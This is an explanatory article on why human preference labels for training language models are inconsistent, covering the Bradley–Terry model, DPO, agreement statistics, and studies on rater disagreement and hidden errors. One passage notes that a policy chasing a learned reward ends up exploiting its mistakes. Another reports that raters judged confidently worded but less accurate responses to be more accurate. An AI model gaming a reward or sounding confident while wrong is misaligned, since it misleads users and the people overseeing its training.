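# Inconsistent human preference labels for language models: why raters disagree as outputs improve, and what can be done

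## What is a preference label, and how is consistency measured?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same request a person, called a rater, judged to be better. The request (the prompt) and its two responses form a preference pair, and a collection of labelled pairs is a preference dataset. Companies that build language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants, collect these labels in large numbers and train on them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a second model to the labels so that it can score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

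Preference labels matter most where no program can check the answer. Software can mark a maths problem because it has a known solution, but a short story or a piece of advice has none. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, gives this as the reason human preferences are still needed alongside automatic marking. But raters often disagree about the same pair, and sometimes change their own choice a week later. Some of this inconsistency is error and some reflects real differences between people. Telling the two apart requires knowing how training uses labels and what the usual measures of agreement count.

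### From one pair to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and the model writes two answers, one a bare list and the other a list with a paragraph on each idea. A rater prefers the longer one. In the simplest format, the dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but not how close the choice was or why the rater made it. Some datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, record more. Three to five raters compared each pair, and each rater gave a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two explaining it.

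Researchers first used the standard pipeline on narrower tasks: continuing a text in a given style (2019) and summarising (2020). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to a broad range of written instructions to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers. Raters then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K*−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 preference pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

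To get from choices to numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how they relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, and ≻ means "is preferred to". The function *r* gives each response its score, and σ, the logistic function, converts the difference between two scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score does not change it.

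Fitting this model to *N* labelled pairs by maximum likelihood gives the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_k, y_{w,k}) - r_\theta(x_k, y_{l,k})\big)$$

The symbol θ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, *y*_w for the response the rater preferred (the winner) and *y*_l for the loser. A pair adds about 0.05 to the sum if the winner scores 3 points above the loser, and about 3.05 if it scores 3 points below. In the second case, training pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's.

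If seven raters choose the first response and three choose the second, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is lowest at a score difference of log(7/3), or about 0.85. The model therefore treats a split vote as a small difference in underlying quality between the two responses. That is reasonable if all ten raters hesitated between two nearly equal answers, but wrong if seven firmly wanted brevity and three firmly wanted detail.

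In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage, because a policy that chases a learned score too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out, the best possible model under a reward and a drift penalty has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

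$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives to response *y*, π_ref is the same for the model before training, β is the strength of the penalty, and *c*(*x*) depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so *c*(*x*) cancels and the language model can train on preference pairs directly. The assumption about raters is the same in both methods.

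### Between raters, within one rater, and within a set of choices

Disagreement between raters is the most familiar inconsistency, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts a good deal of it even when the only errors come from ordinary wavering. If each rater independently picks the better response with probability *p*, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1−*p*)². At a score difference of 1, where *p* is 73%, they agree 61% of the time. For two raters to agree on 73% of pairs, each has to pick the better response about 84% of the time.

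A rater can also contradict her own earlier judgment. Her self-consistency is how often she gives the same label when shown the same pair again after a delay. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how alike two responses were, reversed the order of the responses on the repeat so that a habit of favouring one side of the screen would not be mistaken for a stable opinion. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses terms from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff for three kinds of agreement: stability (a rater with herself), reproducibility (raters with each other) and accuracy (raters with a known standard).

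Comparing stability (how often raters match their own earlier labels) with reproducibility (how often they match each other's) helps show why labels are inconsistent. If all raters shared the same underlying scores and every label were an independent draw from the Bradley–Terry probability, a rater's second label would match her first as often as it matched a colleague's. If raters match themselves clearly more often than they match each other, and are not just remembering their earlier answers, then they differ in some stable way, and random slips cannot explain all of their disagreement.

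Raters who disagree consistently may not have different preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test, yet is answering a different question from a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Repeating the test exposes labels with no settled view behind them, but not a consistent misreading of the instructions.

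The third inconsistency is a cycle among three or more responses, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Single scores cannot represent a cycle because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes, if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. One observed cycle is weak evidence of a cyclic preference. If three responses are equally good and a rater tosses a coin for each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look irrational by chance. A proper test compares how often each response beats the others over repeated choices. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied this condition, called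 strong stochastic transitivity, to choices made by language models and found violations that no single ordering plus random noise could produce. The same test can be used on human raters, but the finding does not carry over to them because the study tested only models.

Cycles can arise even when raters are careful. One cause is using different criteria for different pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test sets this way from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. This shows that cycles are possible but not how common they are, because the researchers selected triples that formed cycles. Combining raters' votes can also produce a cycle. Suppose three raters rank the responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater's ranking is consistent,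 but a majority of two to one prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only score differences matter, and labels are independent across pairs and don't depend on who the rater is. Cycles violate the first two assumptions and stable differences between raters violate the last, but raters can change their answers on close comparisons without violating any of them.

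### Counting agreement

Take two raters who label the same 100 pairs, each time choosing the first or the second response.

| | Rater B: first | Rater B: second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: first | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater A: second | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 28 = 73 pairs, so the agreement rate is 73%, close to the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their own raters. Two people labelling at random would also agree on many pairs. Rater A chooses "first" 60% of the time and rater B 57%, so if their choices had nothing to do with each other they would both choose "first" on 0.60 × 0.57 = 34.2% of pairs and both choose "second" on 0.40 × 0.43 = 17.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 51.4%. Cohen's kappa rescales the observed figure against that baseline:

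$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.73 - 0.514}{1 - 0.514} \approx 0.44$$

*P*_o is observed agreement and *P*_e is chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. These raters are 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This form of kappa suits two raters who have both labelled every item with unordered labels. Fleiss' kappa handles more raters, provided that every item has the same number of labels.

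On a graded scale, plain kappa counts "slightly better" against "much better" as a complete disagreement. The quadratic-weighted form makes the cost of a disagreement grow with the square of its distance. In the notation of *TripleGrader* (2026), for grades from 0 to *N*,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\, O_{i,j}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\, E_{i,j}}, \qquad w_{i,j} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{N^2}$$

where *O* is the share of items that one rater graded *i* and the other graded *j*, and *E* is the share that chance would put there. With only two grades the formula gives plain kappa again. On the −3 to +3 preference scale it has an awkward property. If the distance is the difference between scores, labels of +1 and +3 are as far apart as −1 and +1, though the first two raters agree on the winner and the other two do not. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss uses only the winner, so a high weighted kappa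 can coexist with a fair number of contradictory training labels.

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with chance disagreement, but it accepts any number of raters, missing labels, and different types of scale. It is therefore the natural choice for large projects in which each rater sees only part of the data. For two raters and complete unordered labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not equal to it, because alpha estimates chance from both raters' pooled labels. In the example above, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, describes the two as equivalent in this case.

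Gwet's AC is for lopsided labels, with AC1 for unordered labels and AC2 for graded ones. With two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1−*q*), where *q* is the average share of one label, so the correction for chance shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. This makes a difference when, for example, the agreement rate is still 73% but both raters choose "first" on 70 of 100 pairs and "second" on only 3, and disagree on the other 27, 14 one way and 13 the other.

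| Measure | Suits | Balanced labels | Lopsided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | A plain summary, best beside another measure | 73% | 73% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, all items, unordered labels | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two raters, all items, graded scale | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Many raters, missing labels, any scale | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Heavily skewed unordered labels | 0.48 | 0.63 |

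The kappa of 0.02, an example of what the literature calls the kappa paradox, is informative. One rater chose "second" 16 times and the other 17 times, and they coincided on 3 pairs, when chance alone would give 2.7. The two raters therefore have no detectable agreement beyond chance on the rare label. AC1 alone doesn't show this, and kappa alone doesn't show that they agree on most of the data. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), whose raters agreed about 95% of the time and scored 0.945 on AC1 but only "moderate" on kappa, recommends reporting raw agreement, AC1 and kappa together. That seems right, though the table of counts would be even better.

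None of these measures shows whether labels are accurate. Two raters who believe the same confidently stated mistake agree perfectly. James notes that, in general, agreement shows that raters use the labelling scheme consistently but doesn't show whether the scheme captures what it should. Biased instructions can raise agreement, and real differences of interpretation can lower it.

### Why figures from different studies do not line up

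*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) warns that percentage agreement is not directly comparable across preference studies. These figures are often listed together, one per dataset, but teams count agreement differently, so the highest figure does not necessarily come from the most careful team.

The way ties are counted can change an agreement figure by almost twenty points. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), expert raters agreed with each other 63% of the time when ties counted as a third option and 81% of the time when ties were dropped. Correcting for chance agreement, which is 33% with three options and 50% with two, still leaves a gap, with figures of roughly 0.45 and 0.62. Dropping ties also removes the close calls. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gave half a point when only one of the two raters called a tie, and reported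 agreement of 0.72. Converting that figure to either of the other conventions requires knowing how many ties there were. HelpSteer3-Preference had no tie option, so raters who saw no difference still had to choose one response.

Longer scales give raters more ways to differ. Two people who both prefer the second response, one slightly and one strongly, agree on a two-option scale but disagree on a six-option one. A weighted statistic penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, but its value depends on the weights chosen. For one set of ratings on a four-point scale, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. By the verbal bands that many papers borrow from Landis and Koch (1977), agreement is "moderate" without weights and "substantial" with either weighting. The ratings also covered only seven items, and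 changing a single rating would have shifted the weighted kappa by about 0.13.

When most labels fall in one class, raters can agree often and still have a low kappa, as in the lopsided example. The three experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed 92.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.067, because nearly every label was "correct". The same happens when language models act as judges. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), four models agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers were faithful to their sources. But 86% of the labels fell in one class, which raised chance agreement to 74.7%, so Fleiss' kappa was 0.379.

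With preference pairs, the amount of skew can depend entirely on how a team codes the choices. Suppose the lopsided labels above meant "new model" and "old model". If the same choices were coded by position on the screen instead, with the order shuffled from pair to pair but the same for both raters, chance agreement would drop to about 50% and kappa would rise from 0.02 to about 0.46. Position coding causes a different problem if raters see the same pair in different orders, because two people who prefer the same response then get opposite labels. Broukhim and colleagues give this as the reason that alpha was near zero for their raw choices (0.010 for spoken responses) but 0.315 for the same raters' scores on a 100-point slider.

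Filtering labels before measuring agreement has the largest effect on the result. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected up to five labels per pair, and the raw labels had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.489. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the further 22% of pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. There are good reasons to clean training data this way, but agreement measured after removing the labels that disagree reflects the filter as well as the raters.

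The successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, was filtered similarly and has a published kappa of 0.890, which Wang and colleagues compare with the older dataset's 0.878. According to the two papers, the newer figure includes pairs whose average preference was zero, while the older one excludes them, so the closer match from the older dataset would be 0.843. Neither paper's headline figure is comparable with an agreement rate like InstructGPT's, which came from a different scale and statistic.

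## Do raters disagree more as model outputs improve?

Raters agree less often about two good answers than about a good answer and a bad one. Several studies found this by comparing different kinds of pairs, each within a single project. It is much less clear whether raters disagree more about model outputs today than in 2022. Published agreement rates show no steady decline, but they come from different tasks, raters and scoring rules, so a decline could easily go unnoticed.

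A fall in agreement could mean either that raters are getting worse at judging, because answers are longer or harder to check, or that they are judging as well as before but comparing answers that are closer in quality.

### How a smaller quality gap lowers agreement

Raters agree less often when the two responses in a pair are closer in quality, even if nothing about the raters changes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the quality gap (the difference in underlying quality between the two responses) alone determines *p*, the chance that a rater picks the better response. It therefore also determines how often two independent raters agree, which is *p*² + (1−*p*)².

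| Quality gap | One rater picks the better response | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Writing Δ for the gap and putting the logistic function into the formula gives

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh^2\!\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\Delta^2}{8} \ \text{ for small } \Delta$$

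When the quality gap between two outputs is small, rater agreement exceeds the 50% expected by chance by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the gap. Halving the gap cuts this excess agreement to about a quarter.

The formula does not include the overall level of quality, so raters should agree on 79% of pairs with a quality gap of 2 whether both responses are excellent or both are poor. Better models lower agreement only if the two responses in each pair become closer in quality. This is likely in ordinary preference collection, where both responses come from one model or from two versions of it.

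Suppose 40% of a model's responses have an obvious flaw, and each pair contains two independent responses from that model. Then 48% of pairs contain one flawed response and one sound one. If raters agree on 91% of those pairs (a quality gap of 3) and on 53% of the others (a gap of 0.5), they agree on 71% overall. Now suppose further training cuts the share of flawed responses to 10%. Only 18% of pairs then have the large gap, and overall agreement falls to 60%, even though raters are as reliable as before on each kind of pair.

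The calculation leaves out stable differences between raters, who can disagree firmly about a pair that each finds easy to judge. It shows how much disagreement could arise because two outputs are close, but a particular dataset may contain more or less.

### Fourteen weeks of labels for Llama 2

The clearest record of one project over time is Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches to train a family of chat models. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different variants of the model, and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". As the model improved, the team used its newest versions to write the responses for the next batch.

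Touvron and colleagues report that over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better/unsure" labels rose "dramatically" and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. They attribute this to the improving model, since raters increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses. The change in labels is consistent with a shrinking quality gap between responses.

But these labels record how close one rater thought two responses were, and they don't compare raters with each other. Two raters can agree that two responses are about equally good. The paper does report that raters agreed more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones, but it gives no figure. The accuracy of its reward model provides indirect evidence. On helpfulness data, the model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had marked it "significantly better" and 54.7% of the time when the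 rater had marked it "negligibly better/unsure". Accuracy would drop this way if raters chose almost at random between similar responses, but also if the reward model were too weak to detect small differences.

Other things changed over the same weeks. The average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average response from 159 to 259. Meta asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. It also kept taking on new raters as the batches grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons. Any of these changes could have made raters less certain, so although strong preferences became rarer while the model improved, these data don't establish that the improvement was the cause.

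The same paper also reports direct evidence on disagreement, from a separate evaluation of the finished models. Three raters compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale, over more than 4,000 prompts. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, varied from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which two models they were comparing. Agreement was lower when the models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT (Llama 2 won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%), and higher when one model was clearly better, as with a mid-sized Llama 2 model and Falcon-40B.

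This is a fairer test than most, because the scale and procedure stayed the same while the models changed. Still, part of the range may come from the statistic, since Gwet's AC2 can rise when labels become lopsided, even if raw agreement stays the same. A comparison with a clear winner produces lopsided labels if the team codes them by model, so its AC2 would be somewhat higher for that reason alone. Raw agreement rates for each comparison would show how much of the difference remains without this effect. Two models with equal win rates can also produce answers of very unequal quality to individual prompts, so closely matched models don't always produce closely matched pairs.

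### Raters agree most about the worst answers

Scores for single answers can also show whether raters agree more at one end of the quality range than at the other. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), 15 native Korean speakers scored answers from 31 language models to 90 prompts, most of them about Korean culture. Two raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a scoring guide and a reference answer that represented a 5. They still gave the same score to only 52.2% of answers; they were one point apart on 30.7% and further apart on 17.1%.

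Raters agreed most on answers that scored 1, and agreed progressively less as scores rose to 5. Some bad answers had obvious faults, such as foreign words scattered through the Korean text or a failure to complete the task, while rating good answers depended more on personal judgment.

Part of this pattern may come from how Son and colleagues calculated it. For each score that one rater gave, they counted how often the other rater gave the same score. If low scores were more common than high ones, two raters would agree by chance more often on a 1 than on a 5. Scoring one answer is also a different task from choosing between two. Still, the result fits the Llama 2 evidence, because comparing two strong answers depends on distinctions at the top of the scale, where these raters agreed least.

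Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh reached a similar conclusion from Persian idioms and proverbs in *FFE-HALLU* (2026). They asked six models for a Persian equivalent of each of 200 English expressions. Two native speakers labelled each output as correct, as a real expression with the wrong meaning, or as a "hallucination", which included invented expressions and word-for-word translations.

| Model | Correct outputs | Raters' agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
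|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 15.0% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

Raters had the highest raw agreement on Qwen3, the worst model, but also the lowest kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The two measures differ because 94% of Qwen3's outputs were hallucinations, so raters would agree on almost nine in ten by chance alone.

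Hosseini and colleagues use the raw agreement rate. They argue that native speakers can easily spot clumsily invented expressions, while stronger models produce borderline ones that are plausible but subtly wrong. The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it in this task comes almost entirely from Qwen3. Among the other five models, agreement stays between 88% and 92% and does not fall as the models get better.

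Models in the same study also produced idioms from descriptions of their meanings. The published rater agreement is 94.0% with a kappa of 0.58 for Qwen3, and 91.5% with a kappa of 0.84 for GPT-4.1. Raters labeled about 70% of Qwen3's idioms as hallucinated, 24% as having the wrong meaning and 7% as correct. Those shares imply chance agreement of about 54%, so with 94.0% observed agreement, kappa should be near 0.87. Lopsided labels therefore do not explain the lower kappa for Qwen3 on this task. One of the two published figures for Qwen3 is probably wrong, so the translation results are better evidence.

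### When nearly every output is good

Qwen3's kappa was low because nearly all of its outputs were bad. Kappa is also low when nearly all outputs are good, which matters more here because models are improving. A team that tracked kappa over several generations of a model could see it fall sharply even though its raters still agreed almost all the time.

*ragR* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two raters agreed 96.7% of the time but had a kappa of 0. They judged whether retrieved documents supported each of 30 statements, and differed on one. One rater had marked every statement as supported, and a rater who gives only one label can't agree with anyone beyond chance. In two other experiments in the same paper, both raters called every answer fully relevant. Weighted kappa is undefined in that case because it divides by an expected disagreement of zero, while Gwet's AC2 is 1.

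Graded scales have a similar ceiling. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three raters used a 1-to-5 scale to score answers from a question-answering system in commercial use. Faithfulness to the source documents averaged 4.78, with almost no variation between answers. Scores for relevance and retrieval quality varied more, averaging 4.18 and 4.21, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.50 and 0.60. When every item is near the ceiling, even small differences between raters can lower alpha sharply.

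Pairwise labels coded by shuffled screen position avoid this problem because they stay balanced however good the responses are. If kappa falls on these labels, raters are agreeing less, whereas a fall on pass/fail labels or quality scores may only mean that the model improved.

### Agreement rates from 2022 to 2025

The best-known agreement rates don't fall over time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported agreement of about 63% when training an assistant with human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported 72.6% for the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% for a second group whose labels they didn't use for training. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found 71% agreement among working professionals, with far more capable models and much harder tasks.

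GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark built from real tasks in 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or designing a slide deck. For the 220 tasks in its public set, professionals in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. If more sophisticated output inevitably made raters disagree more, we would expect to see that in these comparisons.

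These four figures still can't be treated as a single series. Anthropic's 63% measures how often its researchers agreed with its contractors, while the others measure agreement within a group of raters. Contractors can agree well with each other but poorly with the researchers if the two groups understand the task differently. The two InstructGPT figures can reasonably be compared because they come from one paper and one kind of task, but they cover two groups of raters at about the same time, so they can't show a trend. The filtered HelpSteer kappas don't belong in the series.

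GDPval also has its own rule for ties. A rater's verdict *H* is 1 if she prefers the model's work, 0 if she prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two raters is

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

averaged over pairs of raters and then over samples. A tie against a win therefore earns half credit. Two people choosing at random among the three verdicts would score 56% by this rule, compared with 33% if only identical verdicts counted. The 71% is further above chance than it would be under a rule that scored random verdicts at 70%, but much less impressive than an exact-match rate of 71% with three options.

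More importantly, Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work raters could more easily tell apart from the expert's. So agreement declined from weaker to stronger models even in the study that looks like the best counterexample. Because every comparison is against human work, the relevant quality gap is between the model and the expert. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of tasks. Under the quality-gap account, agreement should be lowest around such near-parity and should rise again if later models become clearly better than the experts.

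### Agreement on long reports and research ideas in 2026

More recent figures for agreement between raters on long research reports range from 55% to 84%. The lowest comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), in which five experts ranked reports that six literature-search systems had written on computer science questions. Experts gave gold, silver and bronze medals to sets of three reports, with ties allowed, and took 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two experts ranked each set, and they gave the same verdict on 55.0% of 600 pairs of reports.

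The treatment of ties explains a good part of that low figure. When one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, the pair counted as a disagreement. A footnote gives a rate of 82.9% with half credit for such pairs, but that can't be right as described. The experts differed on only 45% of pairs, so half credit could raise the rate to at most 77.5%. The 82.9% would fit full credit, which would mean that one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner on 27.9% of pairs, and that they picked opposite winners on 17.1%. Half credit would then give about 69%, close to GDPval's 71%. Most of the gap between 55% and 71% might therefore come from how ties were scored rather than from a difference between the two groups of experts.

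Hwang and colleagues also list agreement rates of 68%, 68.4% and 84% from three other benchmarks for research reports, and a kappa of 0.87 from a fourth. Two further studies from early 2026 are close to the middle of that range:

- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts, so a change in the mix of topics could move the overall figure without any change in the models.
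- *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which covers reports that combine text and images, found 69.8% agreement among experts. Its authors had balanced the pairs by the systems' scores to avoid trivial comparisons, so this rate probably understates what they would have found on pairs drawn at random.

The first of these papers treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on its labels. The quality-gap formula shows that this limit is too low, because a model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. If every pair were equally hard and raters erred independently, 71.4% agreement would mean that each rater picked the better response about 83% of the time. A model that always picked the better response would then agree with a single rater on about 83% of pairs.

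Experts agreed less often about research ideas written by language models. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts voted between pairs of ideas, and 3,888 of the pairs received votes from at least two experts. They agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.60. These figures seem inconsistent, because an alpha of 0.60 on evenly split two-way choices requires about 80% agreement. They could both be correct if most of the disagreements were between a tie and a win, which a graded form of alpha penalises lightly. An idea also has no finished result to check, so there is no reason to read the difference between 56.8% and InstructGPT's 72.6% as a change over time.

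Hwang and colleagues made the most useful comparison in the 2026 work, using their own data. Their six systems included several of similar quality. When they restricted the analysis to three that were clearly strong, middling and weak, agreement between the experts rose substantially. They changed only the choice of pairs, keeping the same experts, questions and rules for ties. A team can therefore raise or lower its reported agreement just by choosing which systems to compare.

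Such comparisons support the claim that raters disagree more when responses are close in quality, but they don't show whether raters have also become less able to judge. A project could find out by giving its raters a fixed set of old pairs every month, mixed in with pairs from the newest model. If agreement held steady on the old pairs and fell on the new ones, the cause would be something about the new pairs rather than a decline in the raters' ability. The team would also need to include some new pairs with a large known difference in quality, such as a serious error planted in one answer. If raters disagreed about those too, some of them would be missing a real difference, so closeness in quality could not explain the disagreement.

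## What happens when raters cannot check an answer?

A rater who can't tell whether a response is correct has to judge it on something else, such as its length, its fluency or how confident it sounds. Long responses contain more claims to check, and checking specialist ones takes knowledge that few raters have. As models stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining errors are harder to find. Raters disagree when only some of them notice an error, but they can agree on the wrong label if nobody notices it.

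### One error that only some raters see

Suppose two responses about a medicine differ in only one sentence. The first gives the correct range of doses, and the second gives a single dose that is too high. A rater who spots the error chooses the first response, but one who misses it may well choose the second, because a precise figure looks more useful than a range.

If a share *s* of raters see the error and everyone else prefers the flawed response, each rater is right with probability *s*, and two raters agree with probability *s*² + (1−*s*)². The last two columns of the table show what happens if the raters who miss the error guess instead.

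| Raters who see the error | Right, if the rest prefer the flawed response | Two raters agree | Right, if the rest guess | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 95% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 20% | 20% | 68% | 60% | 52% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When 90% of raters see the error, two raters agree 82% of the time, and most labels are right. When half see it, they agree half the time. When only 20% see it, agreement rises to 68%, but four in five labels are wrong. Disagreement therefore rises and then falls as the error gets harder to see. A team that tracked only agreement would think its labels had improved when the share of raters who see the error fell from 50% to 20%, although many more of the labels were wrong.

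Agreement recovers like this only if the raters who miss the error share a reason to prefer the flawed response. If they guess, agreement keeps falling towards 50% as fewer raters see the error. Between these extremes, raters who miss the error choose the flawed response with some probability *b*, so each rater is right with probability 1 − *b*(1−*s*). For *b* above one half, agreement is lowest when *s* = 1 − 1/(2*b*). With *b* at 80%, most raters are wrong once fewer than 37.5% of them see the error. Whether hidden errors produce scattered labels or consistently wrong ones therefore depends on how strongly the surface qualities of a response appeal to raters who haven't checked it.

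### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured this attraction in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). Two separate groups of online raters judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four language models and the rest reference texts from the original datasets. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, such as repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, a factual mistake, or "inconsistency", which here means misrepresenting information in the request.

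A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller effects. The effect of factual errors may be small because raters didn't notice them, rather than because raters care little about facts. Raters in the second group agreed much less about factual errors (a Gwet's AC1 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable error labels alone would weaken the estimated link with overall scores.

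Raters also had little time to check. Hosking and colleagues asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid £0.60 for each pair of responses checked for errors, and median pay came to over £13 an hour. That works out at under three minutes to read the prompt and both responses, look for every kind of error, and search for anything doubtful.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Raters looked for errors as before, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 responses themselves. These are the shares of responses in which each found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

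| Tone of the response | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters' order of accuracy is the reverse of the researchers'. Raters thought the assertive responses were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

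The researchers' own figures are less reliable than they look. The 300 examples cover five styles of response, with about 60 per style, so each percentage in the last column represents between 6 and 14 errors. The researchers could also see the tone of the responses they were checking. The raters' figures use the most common answer among four judgments of each response, so an error that only one of the four raters noticed was not counted. Some individual raters probably did better than the table suggests. Still, none of these problems easily explains the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, and majority voting is a common way to produce training labels.

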